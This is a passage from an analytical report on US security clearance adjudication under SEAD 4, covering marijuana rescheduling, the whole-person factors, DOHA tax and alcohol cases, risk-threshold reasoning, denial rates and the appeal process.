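- is mentally incompetent, according to a court or an agency with the power to decide this.

Agencies can waive these three bars. The adjudicator first considers the case under the ordinary guidelines, as if the bar didn't exist. If she would have approved the person, the agency may grant a "meritorious waiver", which it must record as an exception with a detailed justification. Agencies report the number of waivers and their reasons to the Security Executive Agent every year. The three bars therefore work more like a requirement to justify and report an approval than an absolute prohibition. Only the bar on unlawful drug use and addiction leaves the adjudicator no discretion.

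### What users thought of the guidelines, and what changed

Carney and Marshall-Mies received answers from 244 Defense Department officials. Most were adjudicators, 30 were members of appeal boards, and 11 were administrative judges. The officials rated each guideline on clarity, ease of use, coverage of security concerns, and whether investigations supplied enough information to apply it. The researchers averaged the four ratings into one measure of adequacy.

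About 70 percent of respondents considered the guidelines on finances, crime, alcohol and drugs adequate or better. The figure was 57 percent for foreign preference and 56 percent for emotional, mental and personality disorders. Outside activities and computer misuse came last, at 49 percent each.

Administrative judges were much more critical than adjudicators of the two main foreign guidelines. Only one of the ten judges who rated the foreign influence guideline considered it adequate, compared with 69 percent of adjudicators. The difference was statistically significant despite the very small number of judges.

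These ratings measure whether officials found the guidelines workable, not whether the guidelines identify people who will betray secrets. Finances probably rated well partly because a credit report gives an adjudicator definite information.

Later drafters made many of the changes that users had asked for, but neither the 2005 nor the 2017 text mentions the survey, so its influence is hard to judge. Users had complained that the computer misuse guideline focused on hardware when the real danger came from insiders and hackers. Its disqualifying conditions doubled from four to eight, and they now cover persistent negligence and downloading protected data to an unauthorized system. Users had also asked for more signs of financial irresponsibility, and SEAD 4 includes two of their examples, excessive indebtedness and negative cash flow.

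Users wanted the foreign influence guideline to distinguish allies from adversaries. Under the 1997 guidelines, an immediate relative who was a foreign citizen could raise a concern regardless of the country. The 2005 revision added the country as a factor for adjudicators to consider, and under SEAD 4 a foreign contact raises a concern only if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure.

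The drafters did the opposite of what users wanted on two subjects. Users wanted to require clearance holders to renounce any foreign citizenship and give up their foreign passports. Under SEAD 4, dual citizenship is not disqualifying in itself, and holding a foreign passport is a problem only if the person fails to report it. Users also wanted psychological cases to require a specific diagnosis, but adjudicators have not needed one since 2005. The guideline on outside activities, one of the two lowest rated, has hardly changed.

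Users' most general complaint was about vague words such as "recent", "isolated" and "serious", and they asked for guidance and examples. By 2017 the drafters had mostly replaced "not recent" with a longer test of whether the behavior is unlikely to recur and does not cast doubt on the person's current reliability. This is closer to what the government wants to know, but no easier to apply consistently. The 1997 alcohol guideline had one definite number, at least 12 months without a drink after a diagnosis of abuse or dependence. SEAD 4 replaced this with a "clear and established pattern" of abstinence or reduced drinking, in line with the person's treatment.

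### Marijuana in 2026

The drug guideline depends on federal drug law, which changed in 2026. On 23 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was moving some marijuana products to Schedule III, the third strictest of the five federal lists of controlled drugs. The order covered products approved by the Food and Drug Administration and those regulated under a state medical marijuana license. Other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, the strictest list.

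The change had no practical effect on people with clearances, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026). Guideline H uses the statutory definition of a controlled substance, which covers all five schedules, so it continues to apply to a drug that moves between schedules. The firm advised that clearance holders still may not use medical marijuana, even where state law permits it.

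The definition alone does not settle the matter, though, because Schedule III also includes ketamine and some pain medicines, and Guideline H is mainly about illegal use and misuse, not about taking a medicine as prescribed. It is less clear whether a patient who follows a state's medical program is now also obeying federal law. This matters because the Bond Amendment bars unlawful users with no possibility of a waiver. Until the government clarifies this, following the firm's advice is the safe course.

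In December 2021 the DNI instructed agencies that past recreational marijuana use is relevant but "not determinative", as the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals noted in a 2026 decision. Adjudicators still ask how recently and how often a person used the drug, whether she intends to continue, and whether she generally obeys federal law, according to ClearanceJobs' *Marijuana Reclassification and Security Clearances* (2026).

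Legalization would not excuse earlier marijuana use either. Tully Legal's *Schedule III Cannabis Won't Change Much for Security Clearance Holders* argues that someone who used the drug in 2026 would still have broken the law of 2026, even if Congress legalized it in 2028. This follows from the guideline's reasoning, which concerns willingness to break rules as well as the effects of drugs. But marijuana use becomes weaker evidence of a general willingness to break rules as more people who otherwise obey the law use it. Twenty-four states and Washington, D.C., now allow recreational use by adults, according to National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026).

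The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) is also considering whether to move all marijuana to Schedule III. It held hearings in the summer, and its chief administrative law judge paused the case on 29 September to consider a GAO report on how the government schedules drugs. The parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026), but the DEA had still not decided by 18 November (Legal 500, *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains*, 2026). Even if the DEA approves the move, marijuana will remain a controlled substance under Guideline H.

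Rescheduling marijuana leaves adjudicators free to draw the same inference from past use as before. A bill proposed by Representatives Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, and Zachary Nunn, a Republican, would stop agencies from denying people clearances over past marijuana use, as Angell reported in *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (2026). It would also offer relief to people who have already lost opportunities for that reason.

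## Weighing the whole person

The thirteen guidelines help an adjudicator sort the facts in a file, but she still has to weigh them together. If the engineer from the earlier example has an unpaid debt, an old arrest and a spotless record with classified documents, no single guideline settles the case. The Security Executive Agent relies on the whole-person concept for this judgment. The adjudicator must examine a long enough period of the person's life and consider all available, reliable information, favorable and unfavorable, before making one common-sense judgment about whether the person is an acceptable risk.

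An adjudicator applies the whole-person concept within each guideline, when she decides whether a debt or an arrest still raises a concern, and again at the end, when she considers everything together. The final review therefore often covers facts she has already weighed.

### The nine factors

SEAD 4 lists nine factors for judging how much a person's conduct should count. Some concern how bad the conduct was, and others concern what it predicts. The directive does not separate the two, but most of the factors concern one more than the other.

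| Factor | Mainly bears on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, extent and seriousness | How bad it was | A large fraud does more harm than a small one |
| Circumstances, including whether the person knew what she was taking part in | How bad it was | Someone who unknowingly helped a thief did less wrong |
| Frequency and recency | Prediction | An old offense was as bad as a new one, but it is weaker evidence about next year |
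| Age and maturity at the time | Both | Teenagers deserve less blame, and most of them change |
| Voluntariness | Both | An act under threat is less blameworthy and reveals little about what she would do freely |
| Rehabilitation and other permanent changes | Prediction | Treatment doesn't undo the conduct but may prevent more of it |
| Motivation | Both | Greed is worse than desperation and may last longer |
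| Potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress | Prediction | The risk depends partly on what other people might do to her |
| Likelihood of continuation or recurrence | Prediction | This is the forecast itself |

How much someone deserves blame for past conduct can be a poor guide to the risk they pose now. A man who robbed a shop at 18 and has lived quietly for thirty years did something serious, but it predicts little about what he will do next. Someone who has recently started drinking too much may have done nothing terrible, yet the drinking may well get worse. Since clearances exist to keep secrets safe in the future, prediction should in principle matter more than blame. But SEAD 4 doesn't give it priority, so an adjudicator who finds the robbery unforgivable could deny the man a clearance and still comply with the text.

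The factors also overlap. An adjudicator has to estimate the likelihood of recurrence from the person's motives, rehabilitation and recent behavior, which other factors already cover. If she scored each of the nine factors and added up the scores, she would count some facts two or three times.

None of the factors concerns how much damage the person could do. Adjudicators apply the same factors to someone who needs a few Secret documents and someone who will work with the most sensitive intelligence sources, although a mistake about the second person would do far more damage. The factors also fit poorly when the concern is that the applicant has a brother abroad, since the applicant hasn't done anything that an adjudicator could call serious, frequent or voluntary.

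The list gives little space to good qualities. The *Adjudicative Desk Reference* (2014), a handbook of some 500 pages for adjudicators from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), partly fills this gap. It is a job aid rather than policy, and agencies may not cite it as authority for denying a clearance. PERSEREC names three qualities that make someone a good risk: a sense of social responsibility, self-control, and the ability to keep commitments over time. A person who has them may remain a good risk even if she develops a drinking problem or serious debts. The handbook describes these qualities but offers no way to measure them.

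### How the parts combine

The Security Executive Agent gives adjudicators no weights or scoring system. One area of concern may be enough for a denial, even if the conduct is old and happened only once. Several concerns that are each too weak alone may also be enough if together they show a recent or recurring pattern of questionable judgment, irresponsibility or unstable behavior. Favorable information can outweigh either, but no rule sets how much is needed, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

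An agency may also stop investigating, "notwithstanding the whole-person concept", if reliable, significant and disqualifying information emerges early. This saves money on cases that look hopeless, but the agency may never learn facts that might have helped the applicant.

It is easier to see what kind of method this is by comparing it with three explicit rules.

Under a **checklist** rule, any listed problem leads to a denial. The statutory bar on unlawful drug users works this way, and the rule on refusing to cooperate nearly does. SEAD 4 is otherwise not a checklist, because most of its listed conditions only "may be" disqualifying and the applicant can answer them.

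Under a **weighted sum**, each problem adds points, and the applicant fails if her total exceeds a limit. Say the limit is 6, and the engineer gets 2 points for two debts that briefly went to collection, 2 for an old bar fight and 3 for misusing work time. She would pass with any two of these but fail with all three. The provision for combining weak concerns resembles this rule. However, adjudicators may give a fact more or less weight depending on the facts around it. An unpaid tax bill is a moderate concern, but a much larger one if the applicant lied about it. A designer could handle this by assigning extra points to particular combinations, but there would be a great many of them.

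An agency could set a threshold on estimated risk, refusing anyone whose probability of compromising secrets it estimates to be above, say, 1 in 1,000. This rule is closest to the stated aim of identifying acceptable risks, but adjudicators don't estimate probabilities, and nobody has told them what level is acceptable. They are also barred from counting mental health counseling alone against a person, whereas a pure risk rule would use any fact that improved the estimate.

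### A tax case from 2026

Most clearance decisions are never published, but DOHA publishes those of its judges, labeling contractor cases "ISCR." *ISCR Case No. 25-00687* (Harvey, 2026), decided in May, concerned a 49-year-old woman whom a contractor had sponsored for a Top Secret clearance. She had held a clearance since 2007, and in 2018 an administrative judge had ruled in her favor despite tax debts and other late payments.

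By April 2026 she owed the federal government about $40,100 in income tax for six tax years. She had too little tax withheld from her pay, although her adjusted gross income was above $100,000 in each of those years. In 2023 she sold her house at a profit of about $90,000, which she spent on her daughter's car loan, her own student loans and other expenses. She told the judge she didn't know why she had not put some of it toward her taxes. She also owed one creditor about $6,000 on four overdue debts.

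She had set up a payment plan with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in December 2022 and paid $250 a month for about a year. She then paid irregularly, stopped for more than ten months, and resumed in June 2025, a month before she received her Statement of Reasons. Her payments rose to $620 a month in January 2026. At that rate, she would need more than five years to clear the debt, even without interest.

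The allegations under Guideline E concerned her security questionnaires. In December 2022 and April 2023, she answered "No" when asked whether she had failed to file or pay taxes in the previous seven years. On both dates she owed tax for several past years, and in December 2022 she still hadn't filed her returns for 2019, 2020 and 2021.

**Finances.** Harvey found three disqualifying conditions under Guideline F: inability to pay debts, a history of not meeting obligations, and failure to file or pay taxes. He then considered what might mitigate them:

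- He rejected the argument that the problem was in the past, because an unpaid debt is continuing conduct.
- He gave partial credit for causes beyond her control, including a divorce, brief unemployment and the pandemic. She had not shown that she was unable to make progress sooner.
- He accepted her good-faith effort to repay the four ordinary debts, two of which she had resolved.
- He accepted her arrangement with the IRS as enough to mitigate the tax problems.

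He therefore decided every allegation about money in her favor.

Under Guideline E (personal conduct), he found that she had deliberately falsified her answers. She said she had chosen the wrong answer by accident on the 2022 form, or perhaps hadn't read the whole question, and had answered "No" in 2023 because she had a payment plan. He did not believe either explanation. Her taxes had been an issue at her 2018 hearing, and she had described some of her tax problems on a questionnaire later that year, so she knew that they mattered. None of the mitigating conditions fully applied.

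Harvey found that in July 2022 she had told DOHA in writing that her returns for 2019 to 2021 were unfiled. This shows that she knew about them when she answered "No" less than five months later, but it also gave her little reason to hide them, since the government already had the information. He did not discuss this when he analyzed her intent.

He listed the nine whole-person factors and carried over his earlier findings instead of applying them one by one. In her favor, he noted her 2025 degree in cybersecurity, her work for government contractors, her payment plan and her record of paying debts. He found the evidence of falsification more persuasive and denied her a clearance.

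The individual factors support a similar conclusion. The false answers were serious and voluntary, and he found that she gave them knowingly. She gave them twice within about four months, in her mid-forties. She still denied any intent to deceive, so there was little sign of rehabilitation. The potential for pressure was probably low because the government now knew about the debts. The likelihood of recurrence was harder to judge, since the last false answer was three years old but she had not admitted it was a lie.

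She appealed to DOHA's three-member Appeal Board, arguing that she had misunderstood the question and had payment arrangements in place when she completed both forms. But Harvey had found that she set up the plan three days after completing the first form. The Board unanimously upheld the denial on 5 June (Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, *ISCR Case No. 25-00687*, 2026).

The Board also approved the judge's use of the applicant's unfiled returns, which the government had left out of the Statement of Reasons. He could not disqualify her because of them, but he could consider them when he assessed her credibility, her mitigation and the whole person. A judge applying the whole-person concept can thus consider adverse facts that the government never formally alleged.

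### If she had answered "Yes"

If she had answered "Yes" on both forms and listed the same debts and missing returns, the government would have had no falsification to allege, and the same judge had already resolved the financial concerns in her favor. On the text, she should then have received her clearance, perhaps with a warning about her taxes. In a recent case that rested on finances alone, *ISCR Case No. 24-01243*, Curry (2026) granted a clearance in July because of the cause of the applicant's financial problems, his steps to resolve them and his current stability.

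Honest answers would not have guaranteed approval, because another judge might have given more weight to the $90,000 or the missed payments. But in her actual case, the two false answers mattered more than the $40,100.

Other cases under the same two guidelines suggest that one unresolved guideline is usually enough for a denial. Duffy (2014), in *ISCR Case No. 13-00137*, considered the reverse situation under the earlier guidelines. The applicant had mitigated the concern about personal conduct but not the one about money, and he lost. Ross (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-00538*, found both mitigated and granted the clearance. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 17-01473* (2018), the applicant had tax liens of more than $100,000, but the Appeal Board held that the finding of falsification was enough by itself to support the denial.

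DOHA judges thus seem to treat the guidelines almost as a checklist, with discretion within each one. They weigh good and bad facts to decide whether a concern remains, but strength under one guideline seldom makes up for failure under another. These cases are too few to show how often judges make exceptions.

### Could the government set thresholds?

PERSEREC's handbook defends the absence of fixed limits by arguing that "the complexity of human behavior severely limits any ability to codify such thresholds", much as the White House had argued in 2005. Another tax case shows the merit of this argument. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00464* (2026) records that Harvey had also denied a clearance to a man who owed about $28,000 in federal tax. He and his wife earned about $409,000 a year, but two of their children were autistic, and one had been in and out of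 psychiatric institutions for two to three years. He had filed several returns late and had no payment plan, which he said the IRS would not give him until it had processed all his returns.

The same judge found a $40,100 debt mitigated and a $28,000 debt not mitigated. No limit on the amount owed could produce both results, but a rule with two or three conditions could, such as one requiring applicants to file all their tax returns and keep to a payment plan. The cases are evidence against a single debt threshold, but not against written rules in general.

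Complexity is also a problem for human judges. If debt has too many causes for a formula to interpret reliably, an adjudicator who reads about it in a file may misinterpret it too. The argument needs evidence that adjudicators make fewer or less serious mistakes than a rule would, and PERSEREC's introduction to adjudication doesn't offer any.

Governments set limits on complicated behavior in other areas. Drivers differ in how well they tolerate alcohol, but the law still sets a maximum blood alcohol level because researchers know roughly how accident risk rises with it. The handbook itself reports that drivers at 0.08 percent or above are at least eight times as likely to die in a crash as those who have drunk little or nothing. Nobody has comparable figures for how the risk of betrayal rises with unpaid tax. This lack of data is a better reason than complexity to avoid thresholds, and research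 could remedy it.

PERSEREC advises adjudicators that "twice a week" is more useful than "frequently", and that a source who calls someone irresponsible should give examples. But even with precise facts, an adjudicator may have no number to compare them with.

### Between yes and no

Besides plain approval or denial, an adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning or with one of four formal exceptions: a condition, a waiver, a deviation or an out-of-scope approval.

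| Outcome | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with a warning | The concern is not serious enough for a denial | Further incidents may lead to revocation |
| Condition | The person can mitigate the concern partly but not completely | Extra measures, such as monitoring, restricted access, regular financial statements or counseling |
| Waiver | A substantial concern would normally prevent approval, but the benefit of approving her clearly outweighs it | Approval, sometimes with conditions |
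| Deviation | The investigation has a significant gap | Approval despite the gap |
| Out of scope | The person's reinvestigation is overdue | Eligibility despite the delay |

A warning doesn't reduce the present risk, but it makes a later claim of ignorance harder to believe. The decision in the tax case records no formal warning to the woman in 2018, but her hearing had a similar effect. Harvey reasoned that the hearing had put her on clear notice that taxes mattered.

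Conditions can reduce the risk. They suit problems that officials can check from outside, such as debts, because a person who must submit regular financial statements can't easily hide new borrowing. They are less suitable for someone who has lied to investigators, since many of them depend on truthful reporting.

A waiver is unusual because the official who approves it considers how useful the person's access would be, while the nine factors concern only the person and the risk. With a waiver, a scientist with rare skills could receive a clearance that the government would refuse to an easily replaceable clerk with the same history. This is sensible if the aim is to weigh risks against benefits, but it means that approval doesn't always reflect the same level of trust. Recording the exception at least lets other officials see the difference.

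The government does not appear to publish how often agencies use each exception, so it is unclear whether the exceptions are a real alternative to denial or a rarely used formality.

### Does the concept constrain adjudicators?

Some practitioners think adjudicators use the whole-person concept mainly to justify decisions they have already made. The National Security Law Firm's *Most People Encounter SEAD-4 Too Late—and Misunderstand It Immediately* claims that the directive tells adjudicators "how to justify the decision they choose". The firm sells representation to applicants, so it benefits if they believe presentation matters more than facts. But its lawyers include former adjudicators and administrative judges, who know the process firsthand.

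The best evidence for this view is a case in which officials read the same record and reached opposite conclusions. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00224* (2026), the applicant had a long history of heavy drinking. By July 2024 he was drinking four to six bourbons a day, five or six days a week. He promised to stop that month, started again in November, and promised again to stop in April and August 2025. A psychologist diagnosed mild alcohol use disorder in early remission and strongly recommended that he abstain and seek therapy, but there was no evidence that he had begun treatment. He also admitted driving while at least "buzzed" once or twice a year.

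A DOHA judge, A. M. Driskill, granted him a clearance, partly because he had been exceptionally candid. The government appealed. Two of the three Board members upheld her decision on 3 June, reasoning that his candor about his setbacks provided "important mitigation under the Whole-Person Concept". The third, Allison Marie, would have reversed it. She argued that candor and predictive reliability are different, because a man can sincerely intend to stop drinking and still fail. Since he had already broken several promises, she wanted evidence that he had changed.

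Marie has the better argument about prediction. The applicant's honesty is good evidence that he will report a relapse, but not that he will avoid one. The majority's result might still be defensible if the government cares more about learning of problems than about preventing every one, but the majority did not make that argument. It cited the whole-person concept without explaining how candor addressed the concern about drinking. If adjudicators can do this, they can use the concept to support almost any sympathetic case.

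Standard wording makes it even harder to see what drives a decision. Harvey used almost the same sentence about the woman with the payment plan and the man with the sick children, writing that neither had established an inability "to make more progress sooner to file and pay" taxes. On appeal, the Board usually accepts a judge's weighing of the evidence unless it is "patently absurd, clearly illogical, or obviously unreasonable", as the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals put it in the man's case, so a judge has room to reach either result within those limits.

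The argument that judges face real constraints starts with their duty to address the important evidence, including evidence against their conclusions. In one case, a judge relied on a psychological evaluation from November 2023 and called it the most recent, without mentioning longer and newer treatment records. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals found this to be an error. Judges also have to be consistent. In the office's *ISCR Case No. 09-01652* (2011), the Board reversed a favorable decision because the judge's findings contradicted each other, although it accepted that a judge may weigh the same conduct differently under different guidelines.

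The tax cases also suggest that the text can influence results. If Harvey had only wanted to deny the woman a clearance, he could easily have used her missed payments and the $90,000 to rule against her on finances too. Instead he applied the mitigating condition for people who have made arrangements with the tax authority. The man had no such arrangement and lost. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the favorable finding on the woman's finances didn't change the outcome, and a judge who wanted to appear balanced could have made the same finding.

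The Board's treatment of candor also follows a pattern. It upheld a clearance for a man who was honest about an unresolved drinking problem, and two days later the same three members upheld a denial for a woman who had lied about a tax problem she was resolving. The results fit the priority Guideline E gives to truthful answers. But the nine factors do not require honesty about drinking to outweigh the drinking itself, as Marie's dissent makes clear.

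On this evidence, the whole-person concept limits a judge's stated reasons more than her decisions. She can't ignore major evidence or contradict herself, and a clear mitigating condition may move her toward approval. But SEAD 4 doesn't specify how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so she has to decide that herself when the evidence is mixed.

Even these limits may be weaker outside DOHA. Its judges publish their reasons and face an appeal, but most cases end with an adjudicator's unpublished decision. Nobody at DOHA reviews an adjudicator's approvals to check whether she weighed the whole person. Giving several adjudicators the same file and seeing whether they agree would be a more direct test of how much the text constrains them.

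## The standard for approval and the right of appeal

After weighing the whole person, an adjudicator can grant approval under SEAD 4 only if the evidence shows that the person's eligibility is "clearly consistent" with the national security interests of the United States. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The applicant therefore has to show that she meets the standard, and the government can refuse her a clearance without showing that she is dangerous.

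Executive Order 10865, which President Eisenhower signed in 1960 and still governs contractor cases, provides that a denial is "in no sense" a judgment about the applicant's loyalty.

### The cost of each mistake

An adjudicator can err by approving someone who later does serious harm or by refusing someone who would have kept every secret. The relative harm of these errors determines how much risk an agency should accept, but SEAD 4 doesn't assign a weight to either.

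Let p be the probability that an applicant will do serious harm if she gets a clearance, M the cost of a wrong approval, and D the cost of a wrong denial. Approving her has an expected cost of pM. Denying her has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, because a denial is a mistake only if she would have been harmless. The agency should approve her when

pM < (1 − p)D, which is the same as p < D / (D + M).

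If a wrong approval does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong denial, the limit is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. At a hundred times the harm it is about 1 percent, and at ten thousand times about 0.01 percent.

With a limit this low, most people an agency rightly refuses would never have done any harm. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example has debts and foreign ties that put her risk at 0.5 percent. The agency should refuse her, even though 199 of every 200 people like her would have protected the secrets.

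The limit should also vary with the job. An applicant with a risk of 0.05 percent should pass if a wrong approval would do a thousand times as much harm as a wrong denial, but not if she would handle intelligence sources whose exposure would do ten thousand times as much harm as a wrong denial. SEAD 4 has the same standard for both jobs.

The limit also depends on whose losses count. A denial can deprive the government of a skilled worker and end the applicant's career. The standard mentions only national interests, which suggests that her career doesn't count. Leaving it out makes D smaller and the limit stricter. If she has rare skills, the government loses more by denying her and the limit rises, which is the reasoning behind a waiver.

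No adjudicator could apply the formula directly, because nobody can tell from a credit report and an interview whether a person's risk is 0.05 percent or 0.2 percent. An adjudicator can more easily judge how much riskier the person is than the average applicant. If the average risk were 0.01 percent and the limit 0.1 percent, a denial would require evidence that serious harm was about ten times as likely as average, which one old bar fight probably wouldn't provide.

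### Why "any doubt" cannot be literal

If adjudicators took the rule on doubt literally, nobody would have a clearance, because they can never be certain about a person's future and so p is never zero. The limit on p falls to zero only if a wrong denial does no harm or a wrong approval does infinite harm. Neither is true, since the government needs people to do classified work and most leaks do limited damage.

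Other parts of SEAD 4 also conflict with the literal reading. An "acceptable security risk" is still a risk, and the mitigating conditions and waivers would be pointless if any concern were enough for a denial.

The rule more plausibly covers doubt about whether the risk is acceptable, not doubt about whether there is any risk. The adjudicator weighs everything first, and if she is still in doubt, she rules against the applicant.

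Even this reading is stricter than the cost calculation. Say the limit is 0.1 percent, and the adjudicator thinks the applicant's risk is equally likely to be 0.02 percent or 0.12 percent. The average is 0.07 percent, so the calculation favors approval. But the risk has an even chance of being above the limit, which is a real doubt, so the rule favors denial. An applicant whose average risk is acceptable can therefore be denied because information is missing or ambiguous, which gives her a strong reason to supply every document that might help.

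### How many people are refused

Agencies refuse very few people, even though the standard sounds severe. According to *An Analysis of Clearance Review Decisions*, a PERSEREC study (Crawford, Youpa and Hagan, 2000), the Defense Department issued 308,495 clearances in 1998 and made 90,184 favorable or other determinations about access to SCI, about 399,000 in all. It recorded 1,114 denials and 2,015 revocations, together equal to about 0.8 percent of that total.

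Another 14,703 cases lapsed because the person left the department's jurisdiction before adjudicators had finished. The department seems to have included these in its total of 17,833 "unfavorable determinations". If all the lapsed cases had ended in denial or revocation, the rate would have been over 4 percent. Many of these people probably left for ordinary reasons, such as the end of their military service, so the true rate is somewhere in between.

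Recent figures are lower but less reliable. According to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, DCSA adjudicated 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances, about 0.2 percent. The article warns that this rate is only a rough indication because it combines denials with revocations and covers several kinds of case. The last published rates for named agencies, from fiscal year 2015, ranged from 0 to 8.5 percent. ODNI's series ends in fiscal year 2019, with the tables on denials redacted. GAO found some more recent statistics unreliable, including denial counts.

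DOHA's director put the favorable rate at 98 percent, which implies up to ten times as many unfavorable outcomes as the 2021 figure. The two figures probably measure different things. Some of the gap could come from cases that lapse after officials find a problem.

Withdrawals keep the official denial rate down. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), known as Directive 5220.6, a contractor case normally ends when the applicant no longer needs access, unless a hearing has begun, officials have issued a decision, or the applicant has a suspended clearance and asks in writing to continue. If the engineer's employer gives her job to someone else soon after she receives a Statement of Reasons, her case can end without a denial.

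Self-selection has a similar effect, because people who expect to fail may never apply and employers may decline to sponsor them. Suppose 1,000 people want cleared jobs and 100 of them have histories that would get them denied. Eighty of those 100 never apply, and 15 withdraw or lose their sponsor when problems emerge. The agency denies the remaining 5 and approves the other 900 people. Its denial rate is 5 out of 905 decisions, or about 0.6 percent, although vetting has kept out all 100. A lax agency that approved nearly every bad risk could report the same rate, so the rate alone is not a reliable measure of how strict an agency is.

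### Contesting a denial

Directive 5220.6 gives contractor employees a fairly full set of rights, though it does not cover access to SCI or special access programs. A contested case goes through these steps:

1. The government sends a Statement of Reasons, which must be as detailed as national security permits.
2. The applicant has 20 days to answer under oath and must admit or deny each allegation. A general denial is not enough, and if she does not answer, DOHA can refuse her without a hearing.
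3. She can ask for a hearing in her answer. If neither side wants one, the government sends her its evidence, and she has 30 days to respond in writing.
4. An administrative judge decides whether each allegation counts against her and whether a clearance meets the standard.
5. Either side can appeal to the Appeal Board within 15 days.

At a hearing, the engineer can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine people who have given evidence against her. The government needs a witness to authenticate the investigators' report, which the adjudicator relied on, before it can give the report to the judge. Ordinary business records don't require a witness.

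As an exception, a judge may consider a statement from a confidential informant whom the applicant can't question, or a classified record that she can't see. The applicant gets a summary, and only the head of the department may then make a final decision against her, after personally reviewing the record.

The process can take many months. Jones, in *DOHA Hearings*, described a software engineer who received her Statement of Reasons on 9 May 2025 and lost her case on 30 January 2026, after 266 days. A government shutdown accounted for 43 of them. DOHA does not publish an average, so it is unclear how typical this was.

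An applicant who loses must wait a year before applying again, and then needs a sponsoring employer and evidence that her circumstances have changed. Even if she wins, she may have lost months of pay. To recover it, she must show by clear and convincing evidence that the department was grossly negligent, so most successful applicants presumably don't get it back.

The General Counsel's 2026 order sends soldiers' and civilian employees' cases to DOHA. According to the law firm JAG Defense, DOHA will review cases that people had already won before DCSA as well as those they lost. DOHA can hold a new hearing if a legal or procedural error seems reasonably likely to have compromised national security.

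### Who has to prove what

The government's lawyer, called Department Counsel, must produce evidence for any allegation that the applicant denies. If the applicant admits an allegation, or Department Counsel proves it, the applicant must rebut, explain or mitigate it. She also has the "ultimate burden of persuasion" under the directive, so she loses if the judge is still undecided at the end.

To establish a disputed fact in a clearance case, the government needs only "substantial evidence", which DOHA describes as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance", as Jones reported. This is a lighter burden than in an ordinary civil lawsuit, where the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

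Suppose the Statement of Reasons alleges that the engineer owes a bank $15,000, and she denies it. A recent credit report would probably be enough to establish the debt. If she answers with an unsigned letter that seems to show she settled the debt, and the judge can't tell whether the letter is genuine, she may well lose. Similar uncertainty in a criminal trial would favor the defendant.

One wrong approval can do more damage than many wrong denials, which supports giving the applicant the burden of persuasion. This is a weaker reason for the low standard of proof. If an allegation has a 40 percent chance of being true, an accurate estimate of the applicant's risk should give it only part of its full weight. A judge who finds the allegation established may treat it as a fact and so overestimate the risk. The low standard of proof also duplicates the protection against uncertainty that the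 government already gets from the applicant's burden.

### What happened in 920 cases

In December 1999, *USA Today* reported that DOHA was clearing people with serious crimes in their past. A Defense Department official asked PERSEREC to check whether the newspaper's 13 cases were typical. Crawford and colleagues examined 920 contractor cases from November 1996 to February 2000. In each case, DOHA had told the applicant that it intended to deny or revoke a clearance.

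| | Judge denied the clearance | Judge approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 643 (70%) | 277 (30%) |
| Appeals | 133, by applicants | 38, by the government |
| Board upheld the judge | 126 | 11 |
| Board reversed the judge | 2 (1.5% of appeals) | 21 (55% of appeals) |
| Board sent the case back | 5 | 6 |

The newspaper's cases were exceptions. All but one had ended in approval, but 86 percent of 456 cases with similar problems, such as fraud, felonies or child abuse, ended in denial. The denial rate was 93 percent where the applicant had falsified something, which fits the weight that Guideline E gives to candor. PERSEREC did not assess whether the approvals in the newspaper's cases were sound, so its figures are evidence against the charge that DOHA was generally lenient, but not against the charge that it had made serious mistakes.

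The 70 percent denial rate is far above the rate for all applicants because officials already intended to refuse these people. Judges still approved 30 percent of them. Some of those approvals may have corrected mistakes, but others probably reflected new evidence, since an applicant can repay a debt or complete treatment before her hearing.

The Appeal Board reversed approvals at a far higher rate than denials, perhaps partly because the two sides chose their appeals differently. The government appealed only 14 percent of its losses, while applicants appealed 21 percent of theirs. Government lawyers could pick the cases in which the judge had made a clear mistake. An applicant whose job is at stake may appeal even when her chances are poor, especially if she has no lawyer to advise against it.

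The legal standard also makes denials easier to defend than approvals. The Board takes no new evidence and checks only whether the evidence could reasonably support the judge's findings, whether the judge followed the required procedures, and whether the conclusions were arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. A judge can justify a denial with one serious doubt that the applicant failed to remove, but to justify an approval the judge has to explain how the applicant removed every serious doubt, which leaves more room for error.

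The Board may also have been more cautious than the judges. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributed, because nobody knows how the Board would have ruled on the cases that neither side appealed. In those years, appeals turned 21 approvals into denials but only 2 denials into approvals, which raised the overall denial rate from 70 to about 72 percent.

Government appeals also differed by subject. Sexual behavior was an issue in 21 percent of them but only 5 percent of all cases. Foreign influence and foreign preference were each an issue in 16 percent of government appeals, compared with 4 and 5 percent of all cases, respectively. Financial problems were an issue in only 3 percent of government appeals but 21 percent of all cases. Government lawyers may have thought judges were too lenient about foreign ties and sexual conduct, or may have found the judges' approvals in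 those cases easier to challenge.

Nobody appears to have published a newer breakdown by stage. The government still appeals approvals. It appealed after Judge Richard Cefola approved an applicant in December 2025 despite allegations about sexual behavior, crime and personal conduct, according to a decision by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. The mix of cases has probably changed a lot since 2000. Finances were an issue in 22 percent of the denials in PERSEREC's sample, but in 78 percent of contractor denials in 2017 (378 of 486), by the count in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. The old reversal rates may therefore be a poor guide to an applicant's chances today.

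### What courts will review

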